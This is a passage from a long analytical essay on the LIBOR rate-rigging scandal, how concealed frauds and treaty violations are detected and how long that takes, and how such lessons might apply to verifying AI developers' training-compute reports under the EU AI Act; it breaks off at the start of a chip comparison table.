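EY could have disproved Wirecard's cash balance by writing to a bank, but no such letter could have settled a dispute over the London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR), because it was based on banks' estimates. Each working day a group of large banks submitted estimates of what they would have to pay to borrow from other banks. The average of these estimates helped set payments on about $400 trillion of contracts, from mortgages to student loans, according to BusinessLIVE's *UK Supreme Court overturns ex-trader Hayes’ 2015 rate-rigging conviction* (2025). Employees at Barclays adjusted its estimates from 2005, at first to benefit the bank's traders and later also to make the bank look sound in the financial crisis. Regulators took action against UBS and Royal Bank of Scotland over their estimates too.

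### How sixteen estimates became one rate

The British Bankers' Association (BBA), a trade body, published LIBOR in several currencies for loans of up to a year. It asked each bank on a panel for the rate at which the bank could borrow a reasonable amount from other banks just before 11 a.m. Thomson Reuters, a data company, collected the answers, checked them for gross errors, dropped the highest and lowest, and averaged the rest. The *Final Notice* (2012) to Barclays from the Financial Services Authority (FSA), Britain's financial regulator until 2013, describes the calculation for dollars, which dropped the four highest and four lowest of 16 answers.

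Dropping the extremes limits how far one bank can move the average, but doesn't prevent it. Suppose the 16 banks submit 3.00%, 3.01% and so on up to 3.15%. The middle eight run from 3.04% to 3.11% and average 3.075%. If the bank at 3.10% submits 2.95% instead, its submission is dropped with the lowest four, and 3.03% enters the average, which falls to about 3.066%. On $100 billion for three months, that difference of 0.00875 percentage points changes the interest by roughly $2.2 million.

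Any submission below 3.03% has the same effect, so one bank gains nothing by going lower. Several banks acting together can lower the average further. If the banks at 3.09, 3.10 and 3.11% all submit 2.95%, the average falls to 3.045%, which is worth $7.5 million on the same sum.

### Requests from the trading desks

In an interest rate swap, one side pays a fixed rate on an agreed sum and the other pays a variable rate, often LIBOR. Traders who hold many swaps know how much they gain or lose when LIBOR moves by a basis point, a hundredth of a percentage point. Traders at Barclays asked the submitters, the employees who chose the rates the bank reported for LIBOR, to report high or low ones. The FSA counted at least 173 such requests for dollar LIBOR between January 2005 and May 2009. Some traders discussed the requests openly at their desks, and one put reminders in his calendar.

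On Friday 10 March 2006 a Barclays trader asked for a very low three-month rate on Monday because his desk had about $80 billion of contracts that depended on it. On Monday the bank's submitter told another trader, "I am going 90 altho 91 is what I should be posting", meaning 4.90% instead of 4.91%. One basis point on $80 billion for three months is worth $2 million. But if Barclays's submission was among the middle eight, which were averaged to set the rate, the change lowered the average by only an eighth of a basis point, worth about $250,000. The first trader had hoped for a submission low enough to be "kicked out" of the average, which would have lowered it further by bringing in another bank's low submission.

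EURIBOR, the equivalent rate for the euro, was harder to move because at least 40 banks contributed. The calculation dropped the top and bottom 15%, which leaves 28 answers from a panel of 40. That may be why Barclays traders made at least 56 requests about EURIBOR to traders at other banks, compared with a handful about dollar LIBOR. One Barclays trader spent months building a position and recruiting traders at other panel banks before 19 March 2007, when many futures contracts settled. On that date, a hedge fund trader warned him that Barclays' very low figure was drawing attention.

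### Looking sound in 2007 and 2008

From the summer of 2007, banks almost stopped lending to one another for longer than overnight. The BBA published each bank's estimates, so a high one could suggest that the bank was in trouble. On 3 September 2007 a Bloomberg column pointed out that Barclays had submitted the highest three-month rates in sterling, euros and dollars, and asked what was wrong at the bank. Senior managers at Barclays worried about the publicity, and less senior managers told the submitters to lower their estimates, a practice that became known as lowballing.

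On 29 November 2007, Barclays was offered one-month dollar loans at 5.60%. Its LIBOR submitter wanted to submit 5.50%, but managers overruled him and the bank submitted 5.30%. On 17 March 2008, after the near-collapse of the American bank Bear Stearns, Barclays cut its one-month submission by 23 basis points and its 12-month submission by 46.

Barclays believed that other banks were submitting even less realistic rates. From September 2007 to the end of 2008, its three-month dollar submission was among the four highest, or tied with one of them, 89% of the time. A bank in the top four can lower its submission without changing LIBOR as long as it stays there, so much of Barclays' own lowballing may have had little effect on the published rate. But if every bank lowers its submission by 20 basis points, LIBOR also falls by 20.

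The two motives could conflict. In a call on 12 September 2007, a submitter said that Barclays' traders stood to gain "a couple of million dollars a basis point" from a high three-month rate. At the time, managers were worried that the bank's answers looked too high.

### Statistical tests

The Wall Street Journal questioned LIBOR in April 2008. On 29 May it compared the rates banks had submitted with the price of credit default swaps, which insure lenders against a borrower's default. If insuring one bank's debt costs 1% a year and insuring another's costs 0.4%, lenders should charge the first bank about 0.6 percentage points more. Several banks had submitted much lower rates than their insurance prices implied. The newspaper acknowledged that its analysis "doesn't prove that banks are lying" (quoted in Abrantes-Metz, Kraten and colleagues, *Libor manipulation?*, 2012).

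The comparison had weaknesses. Default insurance usually covers several years, whereas LIBOR loans lasted at most one. The price of the insurance also depends on how many investors are willing to sell it. Banks were lending so little that there were few actual loans to check either figure against.

Abrantes-Metz and colleagues examined individual banks' answers from January 2007 to May 2008, alongside insurance prices and the banks' market values. They found some anomalous answers but concluded that the evidence was "inconsistent with a material manipulation" of one-month dollar LIBOR. This conclusion concerned the published rate, so it doesn't contradict the later evidence that Barclays submitted figures its own staff thought too low. Comparing the banks with one another would also have shown little if they had all understated their borrowing costs by a similar amount.

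*Financial Market Misconduct and Public Enforcement*, a later study, used far more data, covering submissions from 2001 to 2012. It reports patterns consistent with both motives. The evidence was stronger for the banks that regulators eventually sanctioned, and it disappeared for all banks after investigations began in 2010. Fear of punishment is a plausible reason, though calmer markets would also have reduced the temptation to lowball.

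Tests of published figures were unlikely to catch the smallest adjustments. On 14 December 2006 a Barclays trader asked for a low three-month rate the following Monday, and a submitter set himself a calendar reminder. That Monday Barclays' submission fell by half a basis point, for one day. A statistical test could show that figures were implausible but, like the model that cast doubt on China's fish catches, it could not show what the people who supplied them had intended.

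### What regulators had heard by 2008

Barclays told several authorities that LIBOR was too low but was less frank about its own submissions. On 6 December 2007 its compliance department told the FSA that other banks' rates seemed low and that its own were within a reasonable range. Two days earlier, a submitter had warned a manager that the panel, including Barclays, risked being seen to submit "patently false rates".

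In March 2008 the FSA asked what Barclays was paying to borrow for one year. The submitter planned to say LIBOR plus 20 basis points, but after speaking to a manager he said Barclays was paying LIBOR. On 17 April the same manager came closer to confessing, telling the FSA that Barclays was perhaps "not clean clean, but clean in principle". The bank made similar statements to the BBA and to the New York Fed, part of the American central bank.

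The BBA reviewed LIBOR that summer and considered ways to remove the stigma of a high answer while keeping the process transparent. In August it reported that all the banks were confident that their answers reflected their true costs, and it kept the existing system. The manager who had ordered the cuts at Barclays had written the bank's response to the review.

After the scandal broke, the Financial Services Authority had its internal auditors search 17 million records and read 97,000 documents. They found 74 communications that might have alerted the FSA to lowballing, including 26 that referred to it fairly directly. Staff were preoccupied with keeping banks solvent, and the FSA had no formal responsibility for LIBOR. The auditors found nothing to suggest that anyone had told the FSA about the traders' requests.

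### The messages and the settlement

According to Adair Turner, the FSA's chairman, all the authorities discovered the traders' requests as a by-product of their inquiries into lowballing. *How Far Can Screens Go in Distinguishing Explicit from Tacit Collusion?*, by two of the researchers who had tested the 2007 and 2008 data, notes that the investigations followed the newspaper's articles and the early academic work. So the statistical evidence was useful even though it proved little.

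Investigators could then use the banks' emails, instant messages and records of phone calls to see who had asked for what and how the submitters had replied. The FSA compared 111 requests about dollar LIBOR with Barclays' submissions. About 70% of the submissions were consistent with the request, 14% were inconsistent and the rest were unclear. A submitter who ignored the traders would have matched their requests about half the time, so the five-to-one ratio of consistent to inconsistent submissions suggests that the requests had an influence. Replies such as "Done…for you big boy" are much stronger evidence that submitters complied.

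On 27 June 2012 Barclays settled with three authorities for a total of £290 million (Barclays, 2012). The CFTC, the American derivatives regulator, imposed a $200 million penalty (CFTC, 2012), and the US Department of Justice received $160 million. The FSA fined the bank £59.5 million, after a 30% discount for settling early. Banks and brokers worldwide paid more than $9 billion in fines over the scandal.

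The first public sign of lowballing came in April 2008, about seven months after Barclays started the practice, and confirmation came nearly five years after it started. The traders' requests went on for years without any known warning to a regulator, and were confirmed seven and a half years after the earliest ones the FSA found.

### Rates built on transactions

A government-commissioned review in September 2012 concluded that the process for setting LIBOR was fundamentally flawed. The banks had conflicts of interest that the trade body overseeing them had failed to control. From April 2013 British regulators supervised both the banks' submission of estimates and the running of the benchmark. Parliament also made misleading statements about benchmarks a criminal offence.

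The CFTC had already ordered Barclays to give its own transactions the greatest weight when it chose its LIBOR estimates, and to keep its traders away from its submitters. Barclays had records of its own loans and could have checked its estimates against them earlier, but it did not start spot checks until May 2010.

Regulators eventually replaced LIBOR with rates calculated from actual loans. The main American one, the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), measures the cost of borrowing dollars overnight against US government bonds. The British one, SONIA, measures the cost of borrowing sterling overnight without collateral. A similar euro rate, EONIA, had existed throughout the scandal.

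BusinessLIVE dates the end of LIBOR to 2023, when banks stopped submitting dollar rates. La Télé's *La justice britannique annule les condamnations de cinq ex-traders Barclays* (2026) gives 2024, when the last versions ended. By then, those versions were calculated from other rates by a formula, to allow time to change old contracts. EURIBOR still exists, but is now calculated from transactions where possible.

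Transaction-based rates have their own limits. They need enough loans to average, and in 2008 there were hardly any for three months or a year, which is one reason the replacements use overnight loans. SOFR also measures borrowing against very safe collateral, so it reflects little of how risky lenders consider a bank. Traders can still manipulate a transaction-based rate by making trades. In October 2006 Barclays' cash desk planned to pay for one-month funds on a day when its traders wanted a high EURIBOR, hoping to influence other banks' submissions. Unlike submitting a false estimate, this kind of manipulation costs money, because the trader has to borrow or lend at the distorted price.

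### False statements and honest opinions

Britain's Serious Fraud Office (SFO) charged 20 people over LIBOR and EURIBOR, and nine were convicted. Tom Hayes, a former trader at UBS and Citigroup, was the first to go to prison. A jury convicted him in 2015, and he was sentenced to 14 years. The Court of Appeal cut the sentence to 11 years, and he served five and a half. Carlo Palombo, a former Barclays trader, was sentenced to four years in 2019.

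Hayes admitted that he had asked submitters for figures that would help his trading. He argued that banks could usually justify a range of rates, and that he had asked only for figures within it. The judge told the jury that a submission could not be genuine or honest if the submitter had considered commercial advantage at all, which left them almost nothing to decide on this point.

In January 2022 an American appeals court reversed the convictions of two former Deutsche Bank traders. The Sun Malaysia's *Tom Hayes wins appeal to overturn Libor rigging conviction in UK* compares their case with Hayes's. The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice in Britain, then sent Hayes's and Palombo's cases back to the Court of Appeal, which dismissed their appeals. The law firm Quinn Emanuel counts five decisions in which the Court of Appeal had rejected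 the defendants' main argument.

On 23 July 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously quashed the convictions of Hayes and Palombo. According to its summary of *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)* (2025), a submission was an opinion, because working out a borrowing rate to two or more decimal places required judgment. It could be false only if the submitter did not hold that opinion. A jury might infer this from a trader's request, but a judge could not direct it to do so. The court also rejected the claim that a bank always had to submit the lowest rate available. It added that there was "ample evidence" on which a properly instructed jury could have convicted Hayes.

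The SFO decided not to seek retrials, partly because the men had already served their sentences. On 7 October 2026 the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of five other former Barclays employees, whose juries had heard similar instructions. The Criminal Cases Review Commission had found nothing to distinguish their cases from the first two, according to its *Court of Appeal praises CCRC as five city traders' convictions are quashed* (2026). Two days later the court also overturned the conviction of Christian Bittar, a former Deutsche Bank trader who had pleaded guilty, and said it would give its reasons later, according to Arab News' *London court quashes rate-rigging conviction of ex-Deutsche Bank trader Bittar*. The SFO had considered his conviction safe. Of the nine convictions, only that of Peter Johnson, who also pleaded guilty, remains. In August 2025 the SFO judged it safe as well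 in its *Response to Supreme Court judgment* (2025).

These rulings did not reverse the penalties against the banks, which rested on a different question. The FSA had to show that Barclays took improper considerations into account, while prosecutors had to show that people had agreed to submit false figures. One Barclays submitter told the FSA that he had moved his answers by one or two basis points to suit traders, but thought the bank could still have borrowed at those rates. That broke the FSA's rules, but under the Supreme Court's test a jury might accept that both his original and his adjusted figures were honest.

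The submitter who wrote that he "should be posting" 4.91% would have more trouble, because his message suggests he did not believe his own answer. The clearest falsehoods were probably the lowballed answers. In December 2007 a submitter wrote that his one-month answer was 5.30% although Barclays was paying 5.40%, and that he would have chosen about 5.45% if left alone. Hayes and Palombo, however, stood trial for seeking a trading advantage.

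In all of these examples, the evidence of dishonesty is a remark that someone happened to write down. The CFTC's order required Barclays to document its submissions and to base them on set factors. An investigator with those records can compare an estimate with the method the bank said it would use, without having to find out what the submitter believed.

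## Which evidence uncovered the cases, and how fast

The table compares the cases, counting both detection lags from the start of the concealment. Some of the dates could have been chosen differently. Counting Volkswagen's deception from the 2006 agreement instead of the first sales would add about three years to both its lags. Taking the 2018 paper instead of the 2016 presentation as the first signal of hidden CFC-11 production would add two years to the lag before that signal.

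| Case | Start | First signal | Confirmation | Lag to signal | Lag to confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen diesels | 2009 | 2014, physical trace | 2015, insider | 5 years | 6 years |
| Southern bluefin tuna | c. 1990 | 1996, inspection (patrol flight) | 2006, outside records (partial) | 6 years | 16 years |
| Soviet whaling | 1948 | none dated | 1993, insiders | – | 45 years |
| CFC-11 | c. 2012 | 2016, physical trace | 2018, inspection | 4 years | 6 years |
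| Soviet biological weapons | 1975 | 1979, physical trace | 1992, insiders | 4 years | 17 years |
| Kyshtym explosion | 1957 | 1976, insider (émigré) | 1989, state's admission | 19 years | 32 years |
| Sverdlovsk anthrax | 1979 | 1980, press reports | 1992, state's admission | under 1 year | 13 years |
| Chernobyl accident | 1986 | 1986, physical trace | 1986, state's admission | 2 days | under 3 days |
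| Iraq, nuclear | 1982 | 1990–91, physical trace or insider | 1991, inspection | 9 years | 9 years |
| Iraq, biological | 1991 | 1995, outside records | 1995, outside records, then insider | 4 years | 4 years |
| North Korean plutonium | 1989 | 1992, physical trace | none | 3 years | – |
| WorldCom | 1999 | 2002, regulator's questions | 2002, internal audit | 3 years | 3 years |
| Luckin Coffee | 2019 | 2020, statistical anomaly | 2020, audit | 10 months | 1 year |
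| Wirecard | 2015 | 2019, insider | 2020, outside records | over 3 years | 5 years |
| LIBOR, lowballing | 2007 | 2008, statistical anomaly | 2012, inspection (messages) | 7 months | 5 years |
| LIBOR, traders' requests | 2005 | none known | 2012, inspection (messages) | – | 7½ years |

The median lag is about four years to the first signal and six years to confirmation. Sorting the evidence took some judgement. The filmed count of Luckin's customers doesn't fit neatly into any of the five channels, but it is listed under statistical anomalies because it made the reported sales implausible. Cynthia Cooper at WorldCom was an insider who uncovered the fraud by auditing. Admissions by states settled three of the cases, although an admission is not evidence in itself.

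### Signals, proof and ignored warnings

Thirteen cases have both a dated signal and a confirmation, and in eight of them the two came from different channels. Exhaust readings put Volkswagen under suspicion, but an employee had to explain the software. An insider's documents put Wirecard under suspicion, and two Philippine banks then disproved its cash balance. The definitions partly explain this pattern, because confirmation must come from an authority or the concealer, who can usually see things the first witness could not. By contrast, the fallout alone made denial pointless at Chernobyl, and suppliers' records both raised suspicion about Iraq's biological programme and forced the first admission.

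Routine inspections seldom brought a case to light. IAEA inspectors visited Tuwaitha twice a year, Andersen audited WorldCom every year, and Soviet inspectors sailed with the whaling fleets, but none of them alerted the outside world. North Korea is the clearest exception, because inspectors checking its opening declaration found within two months that dust from a glove box contradicted it. The patrol flight over the closed tuna grounds is another, because inspectors saw the boats themselves. In both cases the inspectors looked at evidence other than the figures they had received.

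Routine inspections can still be useful, because someone who expects to be caught may never start cheating. In *Quantifying the deterrent effect of anti-cartel enforcement*, Davies, Mariuzzo and Ormosi tried to measure this effect for cartels, groups of companies that agree to keep prices high. They used evidence from legal cartels to estimate what would happen without enforcement. Their best estimate is that enforcement deters two thirds of the potential harm. Even on cautious assumptions it deters at least half, which is seven times as much as the authorities detect. The estimate depends on the comparison with legal cartels being sound, but it shows that a count of detected cases is a poor measure of prevention.

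Early warnings often went unconfirmed for years. Confirmation took about ten years for the tuna catches and 12 or 13 for the Soviet biological programme, Kyshtym and Sverdlovsk, but less than a year and a half for both Iraqi programmes, Volkswagen, WorldCom, Luckin and Wirecard. In most of the quicker cases, somebody could withhold something the concealer needed, whereas nobody had comparable leverage over the Soviet Union. Volkswagen wanted a certificate for its new models, Iraq wanted sanctions lifted, and Luckin and Wirecard needed an auditor's approval.

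Some warnings also deserved doubt, such as the gaps in Iraq's accounts in 2003 and the Reagan administration's charge about fungal toxins. A list of confirmed concealments leaves out false alarms like these, so it makes the people who hesitated look more careless than they were.

### Who exposes fraud in companies

The sixteen cases were chosen because they are well known, so they are a poor basis for percentages. Surveys of fraud have larger samples, but they cover somewhat different offences.

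The ACFE survey of 2026 asked fraud examiners about cases they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips uncovered 43% of the cases. Employees sent 55% of those tips, customers 21% and suppliers 11%, so employees' tips uncovered a little under a quarter of all the cases. Internal audits found 15% and reviews by managers 13%, so routine checks did much better than they do in the table. A manager reviewing the accounts of a clerk who steals wants to find the theft, whereas at WorldCom the senior finance managers were hiding the costs themselves.

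The survey's figures on duration fit that explanation. Frauds by ordinary employees typically lasted 8 months, those by managers 14, and those by owners or executives 23. Financial statement fraud, the category closest to WorldCom and Wirecard, made up 6% of the cases and lasted a median of 24 months. Only 5% of all the frauds lasted more than five years. The nearest equivalent in the table is the lag to the first signal, which clearly exceeds five years in three of the 14 dated cases.

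In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at American companies with more than $750 million in assets, drawn from shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004. These frauds are more like the cases here. For each one, they read about 800 news articles to identify who first brought it to light. They excluded the frauds that the company's own governance uncovered, which left 152. Employees exposed 17% of these, short sellers 14.5%, journalists 13%, industry regulators 13%, auditors about 10% and the SEC 7%.

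Dyck and colleagues credit whoever raised the alarm first, who may not be the best-known witness. For Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001, they credit the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, which raised the alarm before Sherron Watkins, the employee the press celebrated as the whistleblower. They concede that employees may have secretly tipped off some of the journalists and analysts they credit, so the 17% share for employees may understate their role. They partly inferred the share for short sellers from unusual bets against a company before the news broke.

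Weighting the frauds by the fines and settlements that followed raised journalists' share to 24%, presumably because a big scandal makes a better story. The weighting matters because a few cases account for most of the money. According to *Fraud Power Laws*, the largest fifth of detected misstatements that inflated income account for 92% of the total amount misstated.

Auditors exposed 6% of the frauds before the Enron and WorldCom scandals and 24% afterwards, when a new standard had given them more responsibility for finding fraud. This is some evidence that routine checks can uncover more cases when the people doing them are told to look for fraud. Auditors still had poor incentives, though, because half of those who exposed a fraud lost the client that year, compared with about 15% of those whose client's fraud came out some other way.

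### The frauds that nobody finds

Estimating how much fraud stays hidden requires a group of companies that were searched much more thoroughly than usual. In their 2023 paper, Dyck and colleagues used the former clients of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. After Enron collapsed, these clients needed new auditors, who had good reason to distrust the old accounts, and journalists and short sellers searched the companies for the next scandal.

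The researchers compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted only frauds that had begun before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. They assumed that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies and that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among them. The share of fraud that normal scrutiny finds is then

share found = (rate of exposed fraud at other companies) / (rate at former Andersen clients)

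If 1% of the other companies and 3% of Andersen's clients had a fraud exposed, the estimate would be that normal scrutiny finds one fraud in three. The actual estimate depends on the definition of fraud. It was 29% for frauds that auditors exposed, 34% for accounts that companies had to correct for more than clerical errors, 47% for securities fraud in general and 52% for cases that the SEC pursued. The preferred estimate is 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24 to 45%. It combines the first two definitions because a new auditor is most likely to find those kinds of fraud.

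The true share of frauds found would be higher than a third if Andersen attracted dishonest clients, and it did audit WorldCom and Waste Management as well as Enron. The researchers compared its clients with other firms on eight measures for 1998 to 2000 and found no sign that Andersen's were worse. Exposure rates in the two groups were also statistically indistinguishable between 2004 and 2006, after the special scrutiny had faded. If the scrutiny missed some frauds, the true share would be lower than a third, which is why the researchers call their figure an upper bound.

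The estimate is imprecise, partly because one of the two measures behind the preferred figure rests on only 21 frauds. Dyck and colleagues put the share of frauds found at a quarter in a 2014 draft, so choices of data and method move it by several percentage points. All of the cases are alleged frauds that ended in settlements, and some may have been negligence. These problems weaken the exact fraction more than the conclusion that most fraud stays hidden.

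### What a yearly detection rate implies

Estimates for cartels usually give a chance of detection per year. In *Price Fixing*, Bryant and Eckard (1991) used the durations of cartels that the US Department of Justice had prosecuted to estimate that the probability of the authorities indicting a price-fixing conspiracy in a given year is at most 13 to 17%.

If the chance of detection is p every year and nothing else ends the scheme, the expected duration is 1/p years, and the share still running after n years is (1 − p)^n. At 15% a year, schemes last about 6.7 years on average, with 44% still running after five years and 20% after ten. Half end within a little over four years, but the long-running schemes raise the average. The expected duration is 7.7 years at 13% and 5.9 years at 17%.

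*Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide* reports a rule of thumb that cartels last five to eight years on average, and warns that some of the data behind it are old. The agreement with 6.7 years is weak support, because both numbers come from discovered cartels.

Many schemes end without being found, when the members quarrel or no longer need to cheat. Suppose that each year 15% of running schemes are caught and another 30% end undetected. The authorities then catch 15 of every 45 schemes that end, or one third, and the average scheme lasts about 2.2 years. A detection rate of 15% a year is therefore compatible with the finding that two thirds of corporate frauds are never discovered.

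The detection rate is unlikely to stay constant. Some schemes, like WorldCom's, have to keep growing, which makes them more conspicuous over time. But careless schemes are caught first, so those that remain are harder to find. If half of all schemes face a 30% chance of detection each year and half face 5%, the average chance in the first year is 17.5%. By the sixth year most of the careless schemes have been caught, and the average for those still running is about 9.5%, although the chance of detecting any particular scheme has not changed.

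In the ACFE figures, the yearly detection rate falls as a fraud gets older. Examiners found 56% of the frauds in their first year, half of the rest in the second, and about 40% of those still left in the third. The survey includes only frauds that were eventually found, so the true rates must be lower, and the decline may be steeper.

Outside events can also suddenly raise the detection rate for many schemes at once. The collapse of Andersen roughly tripled the rate at which its clients' false accounts were exposed. Iraq's nuclear programme stayed hidden through nine years of inspections but was exposed within months of the country losing a war. At a constant detection rate of 15% a year, a closed dictatorship would lose most of its secrets within a decade, but the Soviet Union did not.

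### States and companies

The median lag to confirmation is about five years for the six company rows, counting LIBOR twice, and 13 years for the seven confirmed cases in which a state hid its own activity. Companies have to publish accounts, find lenders and satisfy an auditor, and an employee who resigns can talk to a newspaper. The Soviet state, by contrast, controlled the newspapers and could imprison a biologist for publishing whale catches.

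But five of those seven cases are Soviet. The Soviet Union or its successor confirmed four of them between 1989 and 1993, though they had begun in 1948, 1957, 1975 and 1979. Their lags mostly reflect how long before the end of the Soviet Union each one started. If the country had survived and stayed secretive, all four might be missing from the table. The remaining three, Chernobyl and the two Iraqi programmes, have a median lag of four years, so states would look easier to catch than companies. Leaving out undiscovered cases can therefore reverse a comparison as well as lower a median.

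Inspection rights have made a difference where states accepted them. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons, limits on American and Soviet (later Russian) weapons, and bans on nuclear tests. The strongest widely used system in each group has had "zero known major failures". These systems are IAEA safeguards with the Additional Protocol, the inspections under the INF, START and New START missile treaties, and a worldwide network of about 300 stations that listen for nuclear explosions and sample the air. States attempted at most a few serious violations, such as developing a banned type of missile, and the systems detected all of them.

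The IAEA's older safeguards concentrated on declared plants and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, but Baker finds that each of those weapons programmes was discovered or abandoned before it produced a bomb. The contrast supports the view that access beyond declared sites matters, since the treaties covered the same materials and some of the same states.

A perfect record over a few attempts is weak evidence of reliable detection. A system with a 37% chance of catching each attempt would catch three out of three about once in 20 times. The record also omits any failures that remain secret. Governments that intend to cheat can stay out of the Additional Protocol, because it is voluntary. Uranium and plutonium are also easier to track than most regulated quantities because they are rare and radioactive.

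### How much depends on insiders

The argument that insiders matter most is strongest for hidden stocks. The National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005), an expert assessment for the United States, notes that a building the size of a house could hold hundreds of nuclear weapons. Their radiation is detectable only within about 100 m, even without shielding. The surest way to find such a store is therefore to learn its location from an insider.

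Measurements can check a declared total, but they can miss a hidden amount smaller than their margin of error. The same assessment reports that tests of the graphite in old reactors could give their lifetime plutonium production to within about 2%. The nine graphite reactors at Hanford made 76.4 t, and 2% of that is about 1.5 t, enough for hundreds of bombs.

But insiders whose claims nobody could check, such as Medvedev on Kyshtym or Steven Brabbs at WorldCom, achieved little. Insiders can also be wrong, as the engineer who fled Iraq was about its enriched uranium. Hussein Kamel's statement that Iraq had destroyed its weapons was probably true, but it was not enough on its own to settle the question.

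The insiders who succeeded brought records or pointed to something others could examine. The Soviet biologists had kept catch data, Wirecard's lawyer had documents, and Pasechnik described rooms that inspectors later entered. This fits the view that insiders need physical or documentary backing, though they may supply it themselves. Outside evidence can also make insiders talk, as the road tests did at Volkswagen.

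Some searches need no insider. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Signals in the Noise* describes a two-year pilot project in which the non-profit and a partner ran machine-learning software over more than four million trade records. The search produced 50 new leads on possible illicit nuclear trade. During the project, the US government added at least ten of the companies and other entities that the project had identified to an export control list. Somebody with access still has to investigate such leads, and the method works only for goods that appear in records kept by someone else.

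Speaking up can damage an employee's career. Of the employees in the 2009 study who gave their names, 82% said they had been dismissed, had resigned under pressure or had lost much of their responsibility. The National Research Council discusses laws that would oblige people to report treaty violations and give them immunity, but a state that runs a secret programme is unlikely to enforce such laws.

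Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to expose fraud. Under the American False Claims Act, a person who reports a fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30% of the money recovered. Such claims are most common in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in that industry and 14% elsewhere. The difference remained after they controlled for other features of the industries, though health care employees may also find fraud easier to recognise. Successful claimants in their sample received $46.7 million on average. Because the reward is a share of the money recovered, an employee has a strong reason to collect documents before going to the authorities.

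## What carries over to reports of AI training compute

Regulators have had decades to learn how to check exhaust gases and plutonium, but the EU has required AI developers to declare their training compute only since August 2025. Developers have a reason to prefer a low figure, because a model above the EU's threshold brings extra duties. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, according to *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025).

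### What developers must report

The AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. The developer's notice to the Commission must include the information that shows the model meets this condition, though the developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission learns of an unreported model that poses systemic risk, it can classify the model that way itself, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*.

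California's law on the most advanced models applies to those trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A similar law in New York takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois will require audits from 2028.

The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the EU's rules on 2 August 2026 and can now request documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some requests concerned safety and security, and others, sent to more than 30 companies, concerned copyright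 and training data. Mondaq's account mentions no questions about the amount of compute, but a developer that answers a request misleadingly risks a fine. By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

The European Commission accepts a 30% margin of error in estimates of training compute, so a developer could honestly report 8 × 10^24 FLOP when the true figure is 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the EU's threshold. The Commission also expects developers to document their method and assumptions, much as the American settlement required Barclays to do for its LIBOR submissions.

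### Buildings, power and heat

Large data centres are hard to hide because they need big halls, electrical substations and rows of cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares pictures of two sites with what their owners had announced or been allowed to build.

Khazna, the company building one site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures there were complete. A picture from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the metal framework appears to have been nearing completion only in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but the site's opening date also slipped, from the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026 for the first phase.

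The other is Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. According to the Federation, xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35. After residents complained, xAI began removing the extra turbines. It later got approval for 15 permanent ones, and a satellite picture from October shows 12. Turbines stand in the open, so anyone with a picture can count them, as observers counted Luckin's customers.

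Estimating what happens indoors is harder. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates a site's power from its cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. For Colossus this gives 200 to 500 MW, against a published figure of 300 MW. But cooling equipment shows only how much heat a site can remove, not how much it produces on a given day. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that pictures reveal little about the number and type of chips or the power they use. The Federation's study responds that pictures can still verify construction and give a rough capacity, but are poorly suited to tracking a site once it is running.

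### A large training run in a larger site

A rough calculation gives the share of a site's work that a regulated training run takes up. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second in practice, about 40% of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. Reaching 10^26 FLOP takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 32,000 chips running for 90 days. If each chip needs 1.3 kW, including its share of the server and cooling, the run draws about 42 MW. The Federation's study focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may be in ordinary buildings.

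A 946 MW site, about the size of the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026, could hold roughly 730,000 such chips. If they all worked on the same model, they would perform 10^26 FLOP in about four days, or 1.1% of a year.

An inspector could apply balance accounting to electricity by subtracting the energy that the declared work should have needed from the energy the site used in a year. At full power the site uses about 8,300 GWh a year, of which the run takes 90 GWh. If the estimate for the declared work has a standard error of 5%, the remainder has a standard error of about 410 GWh, so the run would not stand out. An undeclared run would have to reach about 9 × 10^26 FLOP before the remainder was twice its standard error.

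Monthly accounts would work better for a run that occupied the whole site. Four days is 13% of a month, or about 2.7 times a 5% error. A gap that large would occur by chance in roughly one balance in 250, so an inspector who checked ten honest sites every month would get a false alarm about every two years. This assumes that the error is still 5% over a single month.

Newer chips do the same work with less energy. Nvidia's Blackwell chips have a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second. The table assumes they also reach 40% of their peak and draw 2 kW each, including servers and cooling.

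| For a run of 10^26 FLOP | H100 | Blackwell |
|---|---:|---:|
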